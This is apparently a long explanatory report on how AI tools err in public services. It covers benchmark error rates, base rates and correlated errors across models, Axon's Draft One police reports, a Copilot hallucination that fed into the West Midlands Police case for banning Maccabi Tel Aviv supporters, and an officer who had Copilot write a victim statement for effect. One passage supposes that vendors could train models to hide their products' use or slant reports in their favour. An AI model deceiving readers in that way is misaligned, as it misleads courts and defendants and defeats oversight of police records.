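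Padding a text with safe claims lowers its error rate. If a briefing contains 25 claims and 2 are false, the error rate is 8%. Adding 25 correct claims about the country's capital, currency and population lowers the rate to 4%, but the reader still gets the same two falsehoods. The rate also depends on how the grader splits sentences into claims. "The militia took the village in March 2019" could count as one claim, or as two, about who took the village and when. If only the date is wrong, the sentence's error rate is 100% when counted as one claim and 50% when counted as two.

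The method also gives every claim the same weight. A wrong population figure counts as much as a wrong statement about which militia controls an asylum seeker's village, though only the second could decide the case. Grading is least reliable for local facts like this, because a search may find nothing about a small village, or only the outdated page that caused the model's error.

### Errors on legal questions

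*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on specific, checkable questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. GPT-4, the most accurate model tested, answered 58% of the questions incorrectly, and Llama 2, the least accurate, answered 88% incorrectly.

The test was hard because its cases were chosen at random, and most court cases are obscure. The 58% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often GPT-4 misstated well-known law. It is more relevant to a tribunal or benefits office, whose staff may need an obscure ruling because it resembles the case before them.

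There appears to be no published repeat of this test on the leading models of late 2026, so nobody can say exactly how far the 58% has fallen. The nearest substitutes measure other things. AA-Omniscience, for example, includes questions that refer to particular sections of legislation, but its headline scores combine law with five other fields. In November 2025, models from three companies led in different fields, so the best model overall may not be the best at law.

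A test from the legal software company Harvey has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, models produce complete documents from source files, and three models grade them. A document that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This is closer to how a lawyer would judge a colleague's draft, but a model given source files should be less likely to invent a case than one answering from memory.

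Models have very probably improved a great deal on Dahl and colleagues' questions, because they have improved a great deal on other questions they answer from memory. The 58% figure is not current, since it comes from models that developers replaced long ago. But Fable 5.2 still gets about one in eight of AA-Omniscience's questions wrong, and the improvement doesn't help a lawyer who files an invented case. Legal research tools that search case law before they answer need separate tests.

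### Why these rates don't carry over to an agency's files

The benefits office can't use 12% or 4% as the error rate for its own summaries, because the questions in AA-Omniscience are about published facts, and nearly everything that matters in Lima's file appears nowhere else. How much a model knows about coal coke doesn't determine whether it will copy her prescription correctly or overlook the page it's on.

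High scores on general tests don't guarantee good work on an organisation's own tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None met the group's standard for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

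Agencies also tend to use older or smaller models than those that top the leaderboards. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) uses GPT OSS 120B to summarise referrals. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that this model answered about as many questions correctly as Claude Haiku 4.5 (16%), but was less reliable because it guessed more. They judged it unsuitable for uses that depend on factual accuracy, despite its strong results on tests of general ability. The DBS gives the model documents to work from, so a memory test can't predict the error rate of its summaries. Headlines about Fable 5.2 are even less relevant to a person whose referral was summarised, because they concern a different model.

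The inputs also differ. Jackson and colleagues removed ambiguous questions and made sure that each remaining one had a single correct answer and all the context it needed. Case files aren't screened this way, and Lima's contains a badly scanned letter, a transcript with a mistake and health forms that are years out of date. If two doctors disagree about how far she can walk, there is no reference answer, and a good summary would report the disagreement.

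Most tests also ignore omissions. Of the ten statements from Lima's summary that the model rated for confidence, three are false, so checking each claim against the truth gives an error rate of 30%. A faithfulness test gives 20%, because the transcript supports one of the false statements, the one about the shop. If the office counts summaries with at least one error, the rate is 100%. Mentioning the surgeon's letter would have lowered the first two rates only slightly, by adding a correct statement to the total, and left the third unchanged.

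An office can count omissions only on its own files. It could draw a random sample, have experienced caseworkers list the important facts in each file before they see the model's summary, and then check which facts are missing. The Home Office has published error figures for its asylum summaries, which are more useful to it than any leaderboard. But a small sample can make a tool look safer than it is. If caseworkers check 100 summaries and find no serious omission, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a tool with that rate would produce 100 clean summaries about 5% of the time.

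## What an error rate means across many decisions

Even if the benefits office measures its error rate correctly, that rate alone doesn't show how many claimants like Rosa Lima will suffer. That number also depends on how many people the office checks, how often the problem it is looking for occurs, and what it does with the results.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an office has 100,000 claimants, 1% of whom commit fraud. A language model reads every file and flags claimants who show signs of undeclared earnings. It flags 90% of the 1,000 people who commit fraud (900) and 5% of the 99,000 who don't (4,950). Only about 15% of the 5,850 people flagged have committed fraud.

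The supplier could truthfully advertise that the tool is right about 95% of claimants. The share of correct flags is much lower because honest claimants are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber all the fraudsters. This share depends on the base rate, meaning how common fraud is among the people checked:

| Claimants who commit fraud | Fraudsters flagged | Honest people flagged | Flags that are right |
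|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

If the supplier tested the same tool on files of which half were fraudulent, 95% of its flags would be right. An office that expected the same share of correct flags among its own claimants would be badly misled.

### How small error rates add up

If 1% of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, about 9.6% of ten-statement summaries contain at least one error. An office that produced 100,000 such summaries a year would have about 9,600 with an error. A claimant whose case came up for review every year would have a 63% chance of at least one faulty summary within ten years.

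Real errors often cluster, since one bad scan can spoil several statements. In the extreme case, every statement in a summary is wrong or none is. Only 1% of summaries would then contain errors, but those would be worthless. An error rate of 1% per statement could therefore mean that anywhere from 1% to 10% of claimants have a faulty summary.

### What a clean sample can rule out

If the office checks 200 summaries and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across 100,000 summaries, that rate would affect 1,500 people. The highest plausible rate after a check that finds no serious errors is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked, so a check of 100 leaves open a rate of 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the office would have to check about 3,000 summaries without finding a serious error.

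The office would learn even less about small groups from a random sample. If 2% of claimants need an interpreter, a sample of 200 will include about four of them. Finding no errors in those four summaries would be compatible with an error rate of up to 53% in that group, so the office would need to sample the group separately.

### How sure an office should be before it acts

An office can make two kinds of mistake about fraud. It can penalise an honest claimant, at a cost A, or leave a fraudster alone, at a cost B. If the probability of fraud is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × B. Acting is better when

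p > A / (A + B)

If penalising an honest person is ten times as bad as missing a fraudster, the office should act only when p, the probability of fraud, is above 10/11, or about 91%. A flag that is right 15% of the time falls far below that threshold. Stopping payments to everyone flagged would cause 4,950 × 10 = 49,500 units of harm, while ignoring every flag would cause 900. The same reasoning underlies Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers.

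The probability of fraud needed to justify acting depends on the action. If the office only asks for a pay slip, missing a fraudster may be ten times as bad as sending a needless letter. The threshold is then 1/11, or 9%, and the flag justifies the letter. People have to judge how much a wrongly stopped payment matters, because it can't be calculated.

More evidence could raise the chance that a flagged person is a fraudster from 15% to 91%. If the office added a second tool that was equally accurate but made unrelated errors, both tools would flag 810 of the fraudsters and only about 248 honest people. Someone flagged by both would be a fraudster 77% of the time, and someone flagged by three such tools 98% of the time. These figures depend on the tools' errors being unrelated, and language models' errors generally aren't.

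### Why one model is a weak check on another

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

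To work out how often a second model will miss the first one's mistake, an office also needs to know how often each model errs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are unrelated, and 5% if the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 in the written answers of 15 freely downloadable models. At that correlation, both models accept 2.1% of false claims. The weaker model still catches more than half of the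 better model's errors, but four times as many false claims get past both models as would if their errors were unrelated.

A correlation of 0.25 between the two fraud tools' errors would raise the number of honest people flagged by both from 248 to about 1,420. A double flag would then be right 37% of the time instead of 77%.

Buying the second model from another company can help only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues used readings of the models' internal states to judge claims, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they took the readings another way.

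Adding more models also helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, but many items were ambiguous, so some of these errors are open to dispute. On items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth fewer than three independent votes.

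A majority vote can do worse than one good model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 of 330 mathematics problems that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got wrong. No method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right.

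Some of this agreement may come from the tests rather than from similarities between the models. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that models will fail together on hard questions even if they have nothing else in common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that models sometimes agreed on an answer that was marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. But an office that uses a second model as a check has the same problem if a hard file makes both models fail.

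*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found closely matching forecasting errors in models from three companies, and suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar designs as possible causes. In Lima's case, a second model trained on the same outdated web pages would probably repeat the old earnings limit. Any model that checked the summary against the faulty transcript would find no error in the statement that she can walk to the shop. Giving the checker the current rulebook and the audio recording would therefore help more than switching to another company's model.

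### When many offices use one model

Shared errors also affect who gets the wrong decisions. Suppose three offices decide on benefits, housing and travel passes for the same 100,000 people, and each gets 5% of its decisions wrong. Together they make 15,000 wrong decisions. If the errors are unrelated, about 12 people get three wrong decisions. If all three offices use one model and it produces errors for the same people each time, 5,000 people do. *Algorithmic Pluralism*, a 2023 paper, describes such people as locked out of many paths at once.

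Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, but the result shows that using different models does not make employers' decisions independent.

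Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this worry is exaggerated. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. And someone who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the winner has left the pool. Raghavan had earlier helped make the case against shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which proved that decisions can get worse overall if everyone adopts the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate for each user alone.

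The argument about fixed numbers works for council flats, where a flat that one applicant doesn't get goes to another, but not for asylum or disability benefits, where anyone who meets the test qualifies. Hedden and Raghavan concede that a fixed threshold changes the result. If a shared model wrongly puts Lima below the threshold, nobody else is accepted in her place, and another office using the same model may reject her too.

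### How often officials are wrong

The best defence of these tools is that officials make mistakes too. If caseworkers get 8% of decisions wrong on their own and 5% with AI summaries, an office that rejects the tool because it sometimes errs will make 3,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000. The right comparison is between the whole process with the tool and the process it would replace.

Human error rates can be high. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) analysed quality checks on 3,040 British asylum decisions from the year to October 2025. Only 54% were satisfactory. Another 40% had serious flaws but probably the right outcome, and 6% were probably wrong or failed on a matter such as safeguarding. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) put the share with significant or fail-grade errors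 at 42% for a slightly earlier period. Errors affected grants as well as refusals. In a separate check, 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum lacked sufficient evidence.

As with models, the rate depends on what is counted. Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats* calls the 6% figure unrealistically generous, because so many refusals are overturned on appeal. According to ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom*, 39.5% of the 14,117 asylum appeals that judges decided in 2025 succeeded. But that figure isn't the error rate for all decisions, because only refused applicants appeal and judges may hear new evidence. The quality checks are also doubtful, since senior caseworkers who reviewed the checkers' work on decisions found only 38% of it satisfactory.

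Benefit offices also make many mistakes. In SNAP, the American food aid programme, the payment error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to USDA (2026), the department that runs it. The rate measures the money overpaid or underpaid, not the number of households affected. It is based on about 50,000 case files that states review each year, about half of which the department rechecks, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*.

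The evidence for police reports is much thinner. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues had 11 officers deal with a staged domestic dispute, write a report from memory, and then correct it after watching their own footage. On average they corrected 5.4 moderate errors and 0.9 major ones, such as leaving out a use of force. TASER, which made the cameras, paid for the study, and three of the researchers owned shares in the company.

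These figures show that a tool can be an improvement without being perfect, but establishing that a particular tool is one requires a direct comparison, and few exist. In an experiment that the ACLU of Oregon describes, 92 senior police officers read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with an AI tool called Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports were AI-drafted and approved both kinds equally often, but they rated the AI-drafted ones lower on accuracy. The experiment doesn't settle which reports were more accurate, because it relied on readers' ratings rather than a count of errors against the footage. A benefits office could get a better answer by randomly assigning files to caseworkers with and without summaries, then having experts review the decisions without knowing which were made with summaries.

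### Whether machine errors are worse

Critics of these tools argue that an equal error rate can hide unequal harm, because a model repeats the same mistake where officials make different ones. This has some support from Kohli, who estimated that a panel of ten human annotators was worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. But officials in one department can also repeat mistakes, because they share training, targets and bad instructions. The asylum inspectors found that a two-hour limit on interviews was harming decisions across the system. A repeated error is also easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination, for example, is easier to detect when one algorithm produces all the results.

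A model's errors can be traced in some ways that a caseworker's can't. An office can store the model's inputs and outputs and run the case again with one fact changed, as long as it keeps the records and the supplier doesn't replace the model. A caseworker can explain what she was thinking, whereas a model's explanation is more generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. But human decisions can be hard to trace too. The asylum inspectors found that many cases decided through a streamlined process had no minutes explaining why, although the Home Office said it had recorded the reasons elsewhere.

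Scale is a stronger objection. Suppose 250 caseworkers handle 400 files each, and each has a 2% chance of using the wrong earnings limit all year. About five will do so, affecting about 2,000 files. If one tool handles all 100,000 files with the same 2% chance of error, the expected number is also 2,000, but the errors all fall in one year out of 50, on average, when every file is affected. An appeals system that can cope with 2,000 cases a year may be overwhelmed by 10,000, a tenth of the bad year's total. On the other hand, the office could correct all the files at once if it noticed the mistake.

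Cheap tools also lead offices to check people they would otherwise have left alone. If investigators were as accurate as the fraud tool but had time to read only 2,000 of the 100,000 files, they would catch 18 fraudsters and wrongly suspect about 100 honest people. The tool, checking every file with the same error rate, would catch 900 fraudsters and wrongly flag 4,950 honest people, so about 4,850 more honest people would face an inquiry.

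## Errors in police work

Comparing a tool's errors with those of the people who use it requires a record of both. American police forces that draft reports with AI often have no such record, because the best-known tool, Draft One, does not keep its drafts. Its maker is Axon, a body-camera seller formerly called Taser. Fortune (2024) reported that Axon would not disclose how many departments used Draft One. The criminologists Fradella and White (2026) write in *AI is writing police reports* that hundreds now use it.

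A police report is an officer's written account of an incident. It guides charging decisions and plea negotiations, and lawyers can later check the officer's testimony against it. Fradella and White point out that nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to resolve the case. At a trial, a defence lawyer could play footage of the incident and question the officer about an error in the report. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up that opportunity, and a damaging report is one reason to accept a plea deal.

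### From body camera to signed report

Suppose an officer visits a flat where two neighbours are arguing in front of a television. Draft One helps turn her visit into a report in five steps, each of which can introduce errors or leave earlier ones uncorrected.

Errors can enter at the first step, the recording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined public records and Axon's manuals in 2025 and found that the software uses only the dialogue and does not process the video. If one neighbour silently raises a fist, the draft will leave it out unless someone mentions it aloud. Dialogue from a television, however, may get in. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts how an AI tool in Heber City, Utah, picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* in the background and reported that an officer had turned into a frog. That error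 is obvious, but a threat from a crime drama would be harder to spot. The American Civil Liberties Union of North Dakota also cites customers who found that Axon's product did worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and noise.

In the second step, software transcribes the audio. One wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as it did when Rosa Lima's "can't" became "can". Such errors are more likely when people talk over each other.

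A variant of ChatGPT then rewrites the transcript as a first-person narrative by the officer, in the usual format of a police report, although the model has no access to what she saw. It can make mistakes even when the transcript is perfect. EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening, which the model might interpret as agreement or even a confession. The model might also add a threatening gesture because the dialogue seems to imply one.

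In 2024 Axon's AI products manager, Noah Spitzer-Williams, responded to the worry about invention by saying that the company can adjust a "creativity dial" that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have, according to Popular Science's *Cops are using AI software to write police reports*. This is probably the setting that engineers call temperature (T). It raises the probability of each possible continuation to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the audio is unclear, and the model gives a 60% probability to "he threatened me" and 40% to "he never threatened me". At T = 1 it writes the first version 60% of the time, and at T = 0.2 about 88% of the time. A low setting therefore makes unlikely inventions rarer, but it also makes the model produce the most likely reading more often, even when that reading is wrong.

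In the fourth step, the officer edits the draft. It contains bracketed placeholders where she is supposed to add what the audio missed, but she can delete them instead. Fradella and White report that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

Finally, the officer signs an acknowledgement that she used Draft One, reviewed the text and made the edits needed to match her recollection. She is therefore vouching that the draft matches her memory, which is a weaker check than comparing it with the footage. Axon has also told one police department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

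The ACLU objects to the whole sequence, arguing that models make up facts, absorb biases from the internet and can slant a story in ways the officer doesn't notice. In follow-up work, it adds that a draft can contaminate the officer's memory, a problem it considers impossible to solve even in theory. That seems too strong, because a department could require officers to write down what they remember before they see the draft, much as the officers in the staged domestic dispute wrote their reports before watching their footage. But this would take time, and saving time is the main reason to buy the tool.

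### Evidence on time and accuracy

The best evidence on Draft One is about speed. A 2024 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and his colleagues covered 755 reports by 85 officers at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, the first to test the tool. Only some of the officers had access to it, so the researchers could compare reports written with and without it. They used time stamps to measure how long each report took from start to filing. Officers spent nearly an hour on each report, and the tool saved no time, because they had to remove irrelevant details, correct mistakes and add important facts that the draft had missed. Manchester stopped using it the same year.

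Most of the officers still thought Draft One had made them faster, according to a Forbes investigation quoted by Techdirt. This is a reason to discount users' estimates, such as a Heber City sergeant's claim that AI saves him six to eight hours a week. He may be right about his own work, but no timings so far support his claim.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, did not keep the tool after a three-month trial. EFF reports that their deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings but did not find them, partly because officers needed time to review the drafts. Anchorage's conclusion matches Manchester's, but it is weaker evidence than the Manchester time stamps.

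Both trials took place when the underlying models were much weaker. Drafts from newer models probably need fewer corrections, but the recording an officer has to check is just as long. If a report on a 40-minute visit takes 60 minutes to write by hand, an officer who replays the whole recording and spends 20 minutes on corrections saves no time. If she only skims the draft for five minutes, she saves 55 minutes but will miss most of the mistakes that sound plausible. A department that measures only time saved can't tell whether its drafts are good or its officers have stopped checking them.

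In July 2026 Forbes published emails in which police in Lafayette, Indiana, said that Form One, an Axon product that fills in the boxes on a form, got names and number plates wrong, even when they were stated clearly in the footage. The emails are often cited as evidence about Draft One, a different and more complex Axon product. After seven months of testing, one officer wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool.

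Form One's mistakes with names are a reason for caution about Draft One, because a narrative needs names too, and an error in one can send police to the wrong person. But they don't fully support Techdirt's argument that if Form One can't get a name right, there is little reason to trust Draft One with a whole encounter. Names and plates have to be exact, whereas a narrative can still be useful with a slightly wrong phrase. The emails are also complaints from individual officers, so they can't show how often Form One fails.

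In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported a more serious mistake. Police had tested Draft One on a past case involving someone with a hidden firearm, and the draft stated that this person had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the recording, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". Fradella and White open their article with this case.

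The draft reversed the woman's statement on a point that could affect a charge or a decision about bail. But this is a single error, and nobody has published how many drafts the police tested to find it. It was also easier to find because the reviewer was looking for mistakes and had the footage. An officer checking a draft at the end of a shift may be relying on her memory of several similar calls.

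No one appears to have published a count of errors in Draft One reports checked against the footage. Senior officers in one experiment rated AI-drafted reports lower on accuracy, but those ratings measured their impressions, and the Manchester trial measured time. Fradella and White call the early evidence unpromising and the risks significant. The evidence justifies doubts about the promised savings, but it doesn't show whether a department's reports would become more or less accurate.

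### Drafts that nobody keeps

Departments could measure accuracy fairly cheaply if they kept the drafts. Suppose a department stored 1,000 drafts and found that officers had corrected 200 factual errors before signing. If a reviewer then compared 100 of the signed reports with the footage and found five errors, the full set of 1,000 would contain about 50. The drafts would have contained roughly 250 errors, of which officers caught 80%.

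By default, Draft One deletes its draft after an officer copies the text into her report and closes the window, so nobody can later compare the draft with the final report. EFF found that the activity logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what she changed. If a signed report contains a false statement, the record doesn't show whether the officer or the model introduced it. An officer who lied could therefore blame the software, and an officer who made an honest mistake while editing could not prove it.

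EFF concludes that Axon deliberately designed the product to avoid accountability. Axon's explanation partly supports this. At a public discussion, its senior product manager for generative AI said the company discards drafts by design because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure ..." for police and prosecutors. In disclosure, the prosecution hands evidence to the defence. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version of a report.

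Officers have always revised their reports without keeping each version, so the comparison with a word processor is partly fair. But those officers were revising their own text, while the first version from Draft One comes from another source. A defence lawyer could use that version to find out which statements the officer added and which she merely accepted. California lawmakers considered a bill in 2025 to make departments keep the first draft.

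Some departments can't identify the reports they wrote with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires a disclosure sentence at the end of each one, so it could search for "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. Lafayette has no such requirement and told EFF that it could not produce a list. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, needed a list, an Axon representative first said that the software had no filter for this. The company then supplied the data from its internal records.

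The maker may also have an interest in what the reports contain. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) argues that companies could train their models to hide the use of their products or make those products look good. Axon's stun guns are an obvious example, because an officer who fires one has to describe it in a report. No company is known to have done this, but an outsider would find it hard to check without the drafts.

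Prosecutors have started to set their own conditions for AI use in police reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses narratives written with AI assistance. In November 2026, the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026). A refusal is hard to enforce when the finished report doesn't show whether the officer used AI.

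### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

British police used a general-purpose chatbot for research in a case that badly damaged a chief constable's credibility. On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with away supporters banned. The city council's safety advisory group had recommended the ban, largely on advice from West Midlands Police. The force relied heavily on its own account of disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax.

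Two inquiries reconstructed what the force told the group. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews for *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter to the home secretary. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee then published their findings in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The order of events limits what the AI errors can have caused.

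| Date in October 2025 | What the group received from the police | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Oral briefing | No material errors, apart from one about burned flags |
| 10 October | Letter | Several errors about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | Oral briefing, at a meeting where the group confirmed its advice to admit no away supporters | Did not repeat the letter's errors |
| 24 October | Written report, for a fresh review of the advice | Repeated the letter's errors and added more |

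The police officer in charge of tactics wrote the report of 24 October, with approval from the most senior level of the force. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in it.

| Claim in the report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
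| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver |
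| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer had hearing loss |

An interviewee from the force told Cooke's team that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The report gave an opponent, a competition and a date, so the claim looked copied from a fixture list. Anyone could have disproved it by checking a real fixture list.

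The MPs traced more of the errors to AI after seeing confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of these claims were already in the letter of 10 October, which stated that people "were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities. The committee did not publish a breakdown of which claims came from Copilot. At least one error seems to have been human. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption", and Dutch commanders told Cooke's team that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris.

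The imaginary West Ham match can't have caused the group's decision of 16 October, because the group didn't hear of it until eight days later. The AI-generated claims about Amsterdam might have contributed. The police did not repeat the letter's errors in their briefing that day, but Cooke notes that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. The errors in the later report affected the review, which the group's chair had described as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". So Copilot's errors may have helped cause the ban and certainly gave false support for keeping it, but nobody has shown that the group would have decided differently without them. The police also had genuine intelligence about threats to the visiting supporters and a high risk of protest.

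Cooke attributes the errors mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The force had come to see Maccabi supporters as unusually dangerous, and the errors overwhelmingly supported that view. The MPs agreed, and found that the police had failed to do basic checks on information they received, including the AI-generated claims. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part in the recommendation.

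The force's intelligence structure was supposed to validate such material and might have caught the errors, but some of the report's contents never passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Nobody had recorded the 1 October video meeting with the Dutch police, and the West Midlands officer who attended had thrown away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so the original conversation could not be checked. Officers then used the faulty internal report for their public messages, and errors reached the press.

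The force's explanations for the West Ham match were also wrong. On 1 December 2025 Guildford told MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026 he attributed it to a Google search and told them the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this, apologised and said he had answered honestly based on the advice he had received. The MPs accepted that he had not intentionally misled them, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But they criticised his lack of curiosity, because they had asked him about AI a month earlier and others in the force knew the answer by January.

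Further evidence from the force suggested that staff had used Copilot without authorisation. Banning a tool doesn't help much if staff can open it in a browser and paste its output into a document without citing a source. The force would have needed to require a source for every factual claim, which would also have exposed the human errors.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police complaints body, announced on 26 August 2026 that it was investigating five people. It sees an indication that Guildford (who has since left the force), a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC is investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It stresses that notices of investigation don't necessarily lead to disciplinary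 proceedings. It also wrote to the committee that day (*Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct*, 2026).

According to the IOPC's announcement, the report of 24 October underpinned the decision to ban the supporters. But by Cooke's dates, the group had already confirmed the original decision on 16 October, so the report can have supported only the later review.

### A victim's statement written for effect

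An AI-written document can mislead a court even if the facts in it are true. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled on *R v Gibson*, the case of a man who had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two counts of criminal damage. His sentence was 44 months. At the sentencing hearing, the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement, a victim's account of how a crime affected them. A police officer had produced the statement with Copilot.

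*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer used Copilot to write a statement. He uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for the most impactful statement possible. He quoted the sentencing guideline and asked Copilot to make the statement meet the test for the higher category of harm. He added that the goal was to get the highest sentence and "make a judge or reader weep".

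The sentencing judge recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied on only two facts from it, both of which the victim had given in her interview: the offender had worn a balaclava, and she feared he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal therefore found that the statement had not increased the sentence and rejected this ground of appeal. The court nonetheless called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and ruled that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The officer has left frontline duties and is under investigation over this case and others.

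Copilot did what the officer asked, so the fault lay in the request. The statement might have passed a test for hallucinations, because its main facts matched the transcript. But a witness statement should give the witness's own account, and this one presented Copilot's choice of words and emphasis as hers. Dolan and Hill note that police officers may write a statement for a witness, provided it accurately reflects her evidence and she adopts it as true. An exhausted or frightened victim might sign a powerful version of her story without objecting to the parts that overstate what she said.

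The judge noticed because the language was excessive. If an officer had asked for a plain, restrained statement that still met the criteria for the higher category, the result might not have been questioned by any judge. The prompt would reveal the officer's purpose only if the police kept and disclosed it.

The complaints body is also investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire who allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). If the allegation is true, the model influenced judgements that an officer is supposed to make after reading the evidence, which goes further than drafting.

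### An arrest after a face match

Police made a similar mistake with a different technology in the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. She spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after a face-matching system linked her to a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time, and the case against her collapsed.

Lipps's case does not show how often Draft One or Copilot is wrong, but it resembles the cases involving those tools in how the police used the output. Companies that sell facial recognition systems say a match is only a lead, yet officers have arrested people on a mistaken match without further investigation, according to Criminal Legal News. A second look at the photographs could not have cleared Lipps, because she resembled the suspect. The police needed evidence from another source, and her bank had it before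 they arrested her.

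## Errors in asylum, benefits and public advice

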